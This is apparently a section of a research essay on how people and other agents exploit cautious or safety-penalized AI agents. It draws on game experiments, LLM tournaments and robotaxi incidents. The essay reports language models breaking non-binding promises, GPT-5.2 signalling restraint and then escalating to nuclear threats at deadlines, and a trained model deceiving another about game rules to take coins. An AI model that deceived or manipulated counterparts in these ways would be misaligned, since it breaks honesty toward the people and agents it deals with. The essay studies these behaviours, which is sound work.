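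In repeated games, a machine can also protect itself by responding to exploitation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 while playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end. Cooperation started at about the same level as between humans, but it became almost complete only between humans. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that conditional rules, rather than social bonds, sustained cooperation with the AI. If so, a penalty that stopped the agent from retaliating would remove much of people's reason to cooperate with it.

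### Crossing in front of a virtual car

These games describe conflicts in words and points. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) instead gave people virtual-reality headsets and asked them to cross a road as a car approached. The car chose its speed using the same crossing game that Soni and Fox later tested on a real vehicle. It could slow down but never stopped.

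In the first two experiments, with 11 and 9 participants, the car's speed ranged from 30 down to 15 km/h, and people crossed first in 18 of 185 interactions. In the third, with 6 participants, a smaller vehicle on a park path could slow to 4 km/h, and people crossed first in 30 of 88 interactions. The researchers attribute the increase to the lower speed, which is plausible, but the vehicle and the surroundings also changed.

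Participants didn't know that the car drove itself. In the first experiment, the few who crossed ahead of it usually did so after the first trials, once they had seen how it drove. People can learn how much a car yields from its movements alone, so removing its logo may not hide its caution for long. The paper also mentions tests of autonomous minibuses in European cities, where some pedestrians learned within days that the buses would stop and began stepping in front of them on purpose.

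Camara and colleagues also estimated how people weighed a collision against lost time. The best-fitting weights were 330 for a collision and zero for time, though they concede that the data may not distinguish 330 from an infinitely large number. In one of the team's earlier laboratory games, people behaved as if saving time mattered more than avoiding a collision. People also had little fear of Soni and Fox's slow real vehicle. These estimates seem to depend mainly on how dangerous each set-up felt.

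People crossed first more than three times as often in the third experiment as in the second, although the fitted weights were the same in both. A designer who looked only at the weights would miss this change, the one that matters most for exploitation.

### Risk aversion and optimism in bargaining

Nash's theory predicts that a more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share. This is hard to test by watching people bargain, because optimism can hide risk aversion. Dickinson's *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* gives an example in which failed talks lead to an even chance of 100 or 200. A risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would accept any settlement of at least 150. A person whose utility is the square root of the amount would accept as little as 146. But if that same person thinks the chance of getting 200 is 54%, they will hold out for about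 150 and look risk-neutral.

Dickinson therefore measured the two separately in an experiment with 63 pairs of people and no machines. Choices between safer and riskier lotteries showed how risk-averse each person was. Each pair then bargained over $2 in 15 two-minute rounds. In five rounds, both people got nothing if they failed to agree. In the other ten, a random draw divided the money if they failed to agree. The draw varied widely in five of these rounds and narrowly in the other five. Before each of these ten rounds, both people predicted the draw's average result.

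Talks failed 18% of the time when failure left both sides with nothing, 58% with the narrow draw and 61% with the wide one. The draws favoured neither side, but people tended to expect a result in their own favour. With the wide draw, the two sides' average predictions were 35 cents apart. More optimistic pairs were significantly more likely to fail to agree, but risk aversion had no significant effect on failures. More risk-averse sellers made weaker final demands and settled for less, but Dickinson found no such effect for buyers.

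So optimism mattered more than risk aversion here, but these people were only slightly risk-averse. By Nash's rule, a buyer with the average level of risk aversion would still get about 44% of the money from a risk-neutral seller, a loss of only 13 cents. A safety penalty could make an agent much more risk-averse than that. An agent trained to expect the worst if talks fail could also concede as much as a risk-averse one.

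The low failure rate when failed talks left both sides with nothing also suggests that people work hard to avoid a breakdown that would hurt them. Both sides lost equally in those rounds, whereas a penalty for failed talks would impose an extra loss on the agent alone. Dickinson's experiment did not test that condition.

### Testing a disclosed penalty

Karpus and colleagues warn that publicizing AI's benevolence could make people more willing to exploit it. They didn't test this in their experiments, since they never described the AI as benevolent. To test it directly, researchers would tell some people exactly what the machine's penalty is.

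Even then, people might not make full use of the information. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people that a computer would cooperate until they defected and would then defect for the rest of the game. Only 1% to 3% of them behaved exactly as a rational player should, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. The calculations in earlier sections may therefore overestimate how well people would exploit a published penalty, although stepping in front of a car that always stops is a much easier strategy to work out.

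Chicken would be a good game for the test. In the version that Karpus and colleagues used, both players get 70 if both yield and nothing if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. Suppose the machine loses a further P points in its own objective when both go. It then does better by going only if the chance that the person yields is above

(20 + P) / (50 + P)

With no penalty, the machine should go if more than 40% of people yield. In the 2021 experiment, 56% of people yielded to the AI, so an unpenalized machine should go. A penalty of about 18 points is enough to make it yield. If people yielded to the machine as often as they did to each other (69%), the penalty would have to be about 47 points. The new experiment should include penalties below, between and above these two values, and should check whether more people go as the disclosed penalty rises.

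The experiment should also include human players with the same penalty. If people learned that another person would lose an extra 100 points in a collision, some might exploit that person too. Without this comparison, nobody could tell whether people exploited the machine because of its penalty or just because it was a machine. Experimenters should also carefully control how they describe the machine's aims, because Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people's cooperation with a learning algorithm depended on whether it imitated humans or maximized profit.

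Experiments should also test the effect of disclosing the penalty separately from the effect of the machine's behaviour. Some people would read about the penalty, while others would learn that the machine is cautious by meeting it repeatedly. Another comparison would penalise the machine for every attempt to go first, as in the warehouse aisle, instead of for collisions.

Experiments should also vary the stakes and who bears the machine's losses. A second player who exploited the AI in the Trust game gained only 60 cents, and in most of the experiments the AI's points had no stated value to anyone. People might behave differently if they stood to gain $60, or if a named person lost money whenever the machine lost points.

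Such an experiment would also need more people than the earlier ones. Karpus and colleagues had about 100 players in each group for Chicken. A study would need about 210 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as theirs in a two-sided test. It would need several times as many to test whether a penalty increases exploitation of machines more than exploitation of people.

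## Contests between language models

Most of the people in those experiments faced a machine once, for small stakes. Language models can play each other for many rounds, and researchers can read the reasons they write down before each move. None of the models tested this way is known to have a safety penalty. But some held back when their rivals didn't, so the contests show what a model can lose by holding back against an opponent that notices.

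### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which two models led fictional nuclear powers. Payne tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The action didn't have to match the signal, and neither side saw the other's choices until both had moved. The models picked from 30 actions described in words, which Payne scored on a hidden scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A full conventional assault scored 80, moving nuclear weapons forward 175, a tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850. Territory shifted towards the side whose action scored higher,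 in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins–losses, open-ended | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
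| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

(The wins and losses leave out games between copies of the same model.)

The median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the deadline games. Its average action rose only to about the level of the other two models, whose averages hardly changed.

### Restraint that rivals relied on

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and then acted accordingly. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), states, "Opponents learned to trust its passivity". Claude wrote in one game that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and kept doing less than it had signalled. Claude usually kept to its own signals when the stakes were low, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced.

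GPT-5.2 also had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear strength in the open-ended games, according to Payne, and this didn't help it. Li and Dennis's penalized agent would have given way to anyone able to do damage, but GPT-5.2's opponents discounted its ability to do damage because they didn't expect GPT-5.2 to use it.

The evidence that opponents adapted to this restraint is weaker than the win rates suggest. Claude's median highest action was about 850 with or without a deadline, so its escalation levels don't show that it pushed harder because GPT-5.2 held back. The territory rule would also have put the more restrained side at a disadvantage even if its opponent had learned nothing. The best evidence of adaptation is the models' written reasoning, which may not have determined their choices.

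Restraint put neither side at much of a disadvantage when both had it. In the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and after 40 turns one side was ahead by about half a point. The game between two copies of Claude ended in a knockout in seven turns.

No model in any game chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost by escalating less than its rivals, whereas the cautious bargainers in Nash's theory lose by accepting worse terms.

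### Caught out at the deadline

Relying on GPT-5.2's restraint became dangerous when games had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude had almost 4 of the 5 points it needed by turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's caution for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by a knockout. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

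In reputation theory, a patient player gains by building a record of toughness, but GPT-5.2 gained by suddenly departing from a record of restraint. Payne leaves open whether the model planned this or simply changed its behaviour when time ran out.

An agent with a fixed safety penalty could make the same switch. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and the penalty for using nuclear weapons is 30. Early in the game, the agent thinks it has a 60% chance of winning without them and an 80% chance with them. Using them would add 20 points on average, which is less than the penalty, so it holds back. On the last turn it is behind, and its chances are 5% without them and 60% with them. Using them would now add 55 points on average, which is more than the penalty, so it uses them.

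The agent in this example would be easy to exploit early on if its 60% estimate were too optimistic. GPT-5.2 had this weakness, underestimating its opponents' next actions by an average of 43 points on the scale. Bad forecasts may therefore have caused some of its losses, and better forecasts might have reduced those losses without weakening any aversion to escalation.

### The accidents

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the model that had made the move knew it was an accident. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive.

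GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other. The paper's main text corrects a few footnotes that describe these as choices of all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Replacing the two accidental actions with the ones GPT-5.2 chose lowers the median of its highest actions in deadline games from 900 to roughly 790. That is still far above 175, so the accidents don't explain the change in its behaviour. They may have contributed to its success, because both ended the game at once, apparently in GPT-5.2's favour.

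### Where the restraint came from

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate as helpful, harmless and honest. If raters dislike aggressive answers, the model may learn to avoid escalating even in a game that rewards it. He thinks this training gave the model a high threshold for escalation but did not rule it out. Even near the top of the escalation scale, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and never chose all-out war.

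He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, and that differences between the underlying models might explain the restraint. Anthropic and Google also train their models with human feedback, so the technique alone can't explain why only GPT-5.2 held back. We can only infer a preference here from what the model did and wrote, whereas the designer of a penalized agent can find λ in its objective.

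The design of the games may explain some of the behaviour. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players avoided war over a border dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. These players could also write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference mattered.

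The effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the scenarios' stories. In one deadline scenario, Payne told the models that survival required striking first. In another, defeat meant their government would be destroyed. The fairest test was a contest over mining rights, where the side with more territory at turn 15 took everything. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario, and its highest actions were 450 and 725. According to an appendix, GPT-5.2 also held back in the strike-first scenario when no deadline was enforced, but that scenario isn't among the nine open-ended games listed.

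There were also very few games. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 0–4 and 6–2 about 6% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested.

### Cooperation when the game may end soon

An earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), found that an OpenAI model's cooperativeness could help or ruin it, depending on how long its interactions with other players lasted. The study put models into repeated prisoner's dilemmas with ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. After each phase, strategies that had scored above average gained copies and the others lost them, with the total fixed at 24 in most tournaments.

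Each match had a known probability of ending after every round. Let w be the chance of another round, and suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout scores 3/(1 − w) on average, and defecting throughout scores 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation scores higher if w is above one half, so it is the better choice against this opponent when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

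At 75%, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated 95.7% of the time and died out by the third phase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. GPT-4o mini retaliated in five of its 194 decisions, but each match ended before the retaliation could change anything.

The two models had similar average scores over the whole tournament, 2.17 for GPT-4o mini and 2.21 for Gemini. Gemini had the advantage while there were cooperators to exploit. Once the cooperators were gone, the remaining players could earn only about 1 point a round from each other.

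At a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 while Gemini stayed at 2. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined a final tournament with the same chance of ending. After an opponent had exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving of the three, grew from 4 copies to 5, while GPT-4o mini shrank from 4 to 3. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a change of one copy could easily be chance.

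These results apply better to penalties for harming others than to penalties for risk. An agent penalized for harming others would tend to cooperate in this game, as GPT-4o mini did, whereas one penalized for risk would tend to defect, because a cooperator can end up with nothing while a defector always gets at least 1 point.

### Newer models

Models' behavior has changed quickly since then. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's small models had become much less cooperative over several generations, starting from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini. Google's had become more cooperative, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A co-player that relied on the 2025 results would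 now often be wrong about which company's model will cooperate.

Some models could be exploited at the end of a game because they kept cooperating. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. If they played each other at these rates, Gemini would average 3.3 points in that round and Claude 0.4, though the damage would be limited to that one round.

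Cooperative models didn't ask for less when they bargained, so a co-player can't assume a model that cooperates in one game will concede in another. Risk aversion probably doesn't explain the differences in cooperation, because 20 of the 25 models took very few risks in Affonso's tests.

Language models may show the same weakness in negotiations. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents made non-binding deals in a game of conquest. The agents accepted offers without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people, and people were less reliable partners than the agents. Prompts that changed how the agents negotiated raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. The prompts were based on several differences between people and agents, so the gain doesn't show how much accepting offers too readily had hurt the agents.

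### One trusting model among four others

The clearest recent example of one-sided restraint is a game about splitting a restaurant bill. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models order either a cheap or an expensive meal and split the cost equally. Each model gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but each has an incentive to order the expensive one because the others share the cost. Before ordering, each model planned privately, and then the models took turns announcing what they would order. The announcements were not binding.

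Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick nearly always ordered the cheap meal and averaged 2.99 points, even though they usually announced the expensive one. Five copies of GPT-5.2 always ordered the expensive meal and got 2.00. When one Llama joined four copies of GPT-5.2, it scored 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. The Llama would have done better by ordering the expensive meal every time. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, and letting the Llama announce last didn't help.

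GPT-5.2 also ordered the expensive meal when it played with its own copies, so it could profit from the Llama's trust without first detecting it. A cautious agent can lose in the same way to co-players that have never studied it. Claude Opus 4.6, placed among four copies of GPT-5.2, earned 2.00, the same as they did.

Trusting announcements is risky with many models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rates ranged from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. But a model's record in one game does little to predict its behavior in another. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, groups of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of their announcements about meals, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort.

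### Training a model to resist exploitation

A model can also learn to cooperate without letting others take advantage of it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open-weight models in the usual way, each to increase its own reward. All became greedy, including those that had been fairly cooperative at the start.

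The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual result. The new method instead uses

A₁ + β × γ × A₂ × S

Here A₁ and A₂ are the action's advantages for the agent and its partner, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages in the game, weighted toward recent ones.

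Suppose an action takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, and βγ is 1. If the game has gone well for the agent so far and S is 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training reinforces the generous action. If the game has gone badly and S is −2, the total is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, so training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. Unlike the method of Arumugam and colleagues, this one needs no explicit penalty for exploitation.

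In Trust-and-Split, one of the test games, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a secret rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all. A second game, Split No-Comm, has three kinds of items, openly known values and no messages.

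| Agent and partner | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5, 50.6 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Reciprocal agent and defector | 26.2, 30.0 | 82.0, 86.5 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Reciprocal agent and cooperator | 44.9, 37.1 | 134, 102.7 |
| Two reciprocal agents | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |

("Reciprocal agent" means a model trained with Advantage Alignment. Cooperators cooperate unconditionally.)

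Against a defector, the reciprocal agent does almost as well as another defector would. It also changes its partner's incentives, since in both games the partner gets the least by defecting and the most by being reciprocal too.

Two cooperators got 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split. Compared with that, a defector that exploited a cooperator gained only 0.7 points, while the cooperator lost 32. The reciprocal agents also took some advantage of cooperators, and averaged 44.9 points, less than they would have by cooperating.

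The researchers also tested partners that learned to exploit one particular model. A small Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted this and gave up coins. A similar test against GPT-5 nano had the same result, though the researchers ran it only once. When the learner trained against a fixed reciprocal agent instead, it learned to cooperate because cooperation earned more reward.

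This is better evidence of resistance than a test against fixed scripts, since the learner was free to find weaknesses. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the method failed when Piche and colleagues tried it with the same settings on a model from another family. All the games had only two players.

This training might not be compatible with every safety penalty. In Trust-and-Split, retaliation only means asking for more coins, which might incur almost no impact penalty. Retaliating against someone who steps in front of a car would mean threatening to hit them, and hitting people is the harm the penalty is supposed to prevent.

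## Observation: robotaxis in city traffic

Every day, robotaxis encounter people who step into the road. They are probably the clearest example of a deployed AI agent whose caution strangers can see and exploit. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars carry passengers in several American cities and are easy to recognize by their roof sensors.

### The stopping rule

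*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Star, explains that self-driving cars stop if a person is close by. The car doesn't move while the person stays there. Passengers can't take over the driving, and according to InsideEVs, Waymo's remote staff can suggest a way out but can't drive the car. If it remains stuck, the company may have to send a team to recover it.

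Outsiders can't see whether Waymo's software contains an explicit safety penalty, but the cars behave as if they had a very large one for collisions with people. The 1/C rule from the game of Chicken implies that such a car should go only when a collision is very unlikely. When a person is standing at the bumper, the risk is far too high for the car to go, however much the passengers want to leave.

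The cars don't stop for everyone, though. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a columnist, Fowler, who in one week filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop while he was crossing a street. He would step out, look at the car and wait to see what it did. Waymo told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. A large penalty multiplied by a small probability would produce the same behaviour, because someone who hesitates looks unlikely to walk into the car's path. If the software works this way, people get priority by walking on without hesitating, as Schelling's pedestrians did with the trucks.

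Some people use the rule to save time by crossing or cutting in ahead of the car. Others use it to harass passengers or to stop a car they object to. Only the first group is free-riding as the theory predicts, because they save time by leaving the work of avoiding a collision to the car. Harassers and protesters rely on the same caution, but they don't want to get past the car.

### Going first

InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when the Waymos have priority. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she says in a video. Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of self-driving cars in the same way.

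Few cases are as clear, because drivers seldom give their reasons. In Wuhan in the summer of 2024, a couple on a motorcycle swerved in front of a driverless cab and made it brake hard, according to Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). They may ride that way around everyone, so researchers have to compare robotaxis with ordinary cars to find out whether caution attracts such behaviour.

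*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) makes this comparison using Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The paper reports 706 cases where a human driver cut in front of a Waymo and 3,172 where one cut in front of another human-driven vehicle nearby.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
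| Median gap, when the car behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed lost by the car behind in the next two seconds | 2.42 km/h | 1.42 km/h |

Drivers left Waymos about 2 metres less room than they left other cars, although the very smallest gaps were rarer with Waymos. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car that will give way, or they may just have noticed that it brakes reliably and judged a smaller gap to be safe. Either could be exploitation, because exploitation doesn't have to be deliberate. The Waymos slowed by only about 1 km/h more than the other cars did.

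The smaller gaps may also have a cause other than drivers exploiting Waymos. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h for drivers who cut in front of other cars. The researchers take this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room. But a driver who is going faster than the car behind is pulling away from it and needs less space. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the Waymo wasn't closing in on the other car. The researchers' comparison of cars at similar speeds doesn't settle this, because they matched only the speed of the car behind, not the difference in speed between the two cars. Waymos also leave more room ahead of them, which may affect which gaps drivers take. The dataset dates from 2021, long before Waymo changed its driving style.

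*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* found similar behavior in a controlled test. In the Netherlands, 18 people drove near an ordinary car and near one that appeared to drive itself but was secretly driven by a person. They accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car and left less space after overtaking it. Positive information about how the automated car behaved led to closer interactions and more trust. This is the closest test so far to telling people about a machine's penalty and observing how they respond, but it had very few participants.

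Cities already publish such information. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* asks drivers not to cut the cars off and tells them that the cars may stop if their sensors detect something odd. The notice could discourage some drivers from cutting the cars off and give others the idea of doing so.

The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) describes three studies that used cars with hidden or disguised drivers. In two of them, people crossed much as they would in front of an ordinary car, and in the third they felt less comfortable. In one of the three, *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid the driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Hardly anyone had encountered a driverless car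 in 2016, so these people had no chance to learn how one behaves.

In the virtual-reality crossings, people who went first usually did so after they had seen how the car drove. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied such learning on a public road in China. For 20 minutes, 33 people repeatedly crossed an intersection without traffic lights where robotaxis operate. Their trust in the cars rose, and it was higher among people who were less inclined to yield to vehicles and among those who made more careless mistakes as pedestrians. The researchers suggest that these people saw the cars respond safely more often because they gave the cars more occasion to do so.

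If that's right, the least careful pedestrians may be the first to discover how much a robotaxi yields. But the study measured trust, not how people crossed. It had no comparison with ordinary cars, and all participants had instructions to cross as often as possible.

Fines could discourage people from stepping in front of robotaxis, but American law is becoming more lenient toward jaywalking. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* points out that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City decriminalized it between 2020 and 2024. It also argues that robotaxi companies avoid punishing people because a city could ban the companies. It suggests relying on social disapproval, reinforced by a loud alarm when someone interferes with a car.

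### Trapped passengers

A stopped car can't take its passengers away from danger. The Star describes several cases, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, adds a more violent one:

| Date and place | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2024 | Two men stood in front of a Waymo and harassed a passenger, Amina Green | Not reported |
| Los Angeles, May 2025 | Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's car, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up | About 5 minutes |
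| San Francisco, January 2026 | A man punched the windows and threatened to kill Doug Fulop and two other passengers | About 6 minutes |
| San Francisco, May 2026 | Two vandals shattered the windshield in front of Sherman Watson | About 10 minutes |

Fulop and his friends called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. The car drove off only when bystanders distracted the attacker and he moved away. A Waymo spokesperson later called the incident an unfortunate but "rare occurrence", and said support staff had stayed on the phone throughout.

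Watson couldn't sound the horn or get Waymo to move the car. Afterwards, Waymo refused to give him its video of the attack, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. According to Barmann, the police couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

SFist asks whether the car should have tried to get Fulop away from his attacker, even at the risk of striking someone. A penalty for collisions counts the possible injury to the attacker, but not what may happen to the passengers if the car stays still. Inaction baselines have the same fault. If designers added a penalty for danger to passengers, the car would have to weigh one person's safety against another's, and a mistake could kill a bystander. Letting passengers sound the horn would be a much safer improvement.

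Not every passenger wanted the car to behave differently. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe inside and thought that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green felt like "a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than services with drivers, some of whom had made her uncomfortable.

### Protest and vandalism

In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel found that it could immobilize robotaxis with traffic cones. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise. The protesters wanted the cars off the streets, so they had no reason to get past them.

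A man in Denver has used a similar method since Waymo opened there in September 2026. He pulls up in front of a Waymo, sets out cones to keep it in place, and throws eggs at it. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival service's drivers. He may therefore be a competitor of sorts, but nobody has established his motive. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000, or less than $70 per incident. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it found no damage and therefore no crime, but it was still looking for a legal way to stop him.

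San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 after four incidents. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested a man in July 2026 after he allegedly attacked a car in East Hollywood. Caution makes such attacks easier because the car doesn't drive away, but vandals also damage parked cars, so a bolder robotaxi would not be safe from them.

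### How rare is rare?

Waymo's cars made about 15 million trips in 2025, according to The Star. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those trips involved attackers trapping passengers, but if it were, say, 100, that would be one trip in 150,000. Newspapers hear about the attacks that passengers report or film, and bystanders are more likely to post a video of a broken windshield than of an uneventful ride.

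Incident reports also can't show what would have happened if a human had been driving. Some attackers would have picked a different target, and others might have attacked the driver. For free-riding, the most important missing number is how often people could have taken advantage of a robotaxi but didn't. A hundred pedestrians stepping out illegally in front of Waymos would be strong evidence of exploitation if only a thousand had the opportunity and people rarely do this to human drivers, but weak evidence if a million had the opportunity.

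Waymo's recordings could supply much of this information. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the fleet has driven more than 270 million driverless miles and adds another 4 million every week. Researchers could compare how often people take an opportunity to step out or cut in front of a Waymo with how often they do so with other cars on the same streets, and check whether the difference grows as a city gets used to the service.

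### Waymo's more assertive driving

By late 2025, Waymo had made its cars less polite. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that changed lanes in a tunnel, moved off at a four-way stop without waiting their turn, and accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed the front bumper. The cars now also cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because it needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. He also said that overly passive cars disrupt other people's journeys.

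Ludwick's reasons fit the earlier argument that an owner has an incentive to lower the penalty weight when caution costs it business, though he didn't say that people were exploiting the cars. InsideEVs quotes Reddit users in Austin who thought the cars had become more aggressive. If drivers there come to agree, they may be less confident about cutting the cars off.

Waymo doesn't seem to have relaxed the rule about people standing close to the car. SFist found the cars still very cautious around crosswalks in 2026, and the attacks on Fulop and Watson both came after the change. A Waymo now resembles the car that holds its speed at a distance but always brakes close up. Other drivers may yield to it more often, but anyone willing to stand in front of it can still stop it.

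The new style has had some legal consequences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it because it had no driver. Bindley reported that state law was about to change.

In a more serious case, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymos in October 2025 for passing stopped school buses. Waymo said it finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025, and filed a formal recall in December. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after November 17. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked.

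The inquiry is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and its recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. No one has shown that assertive driving caused the violations, which Waymo attributed to a software problem. But a robotaxi that is too timid at a stop sign can still be too careless beside a stopped school bus, where cars should be especially careful because a child may run out from behind it.

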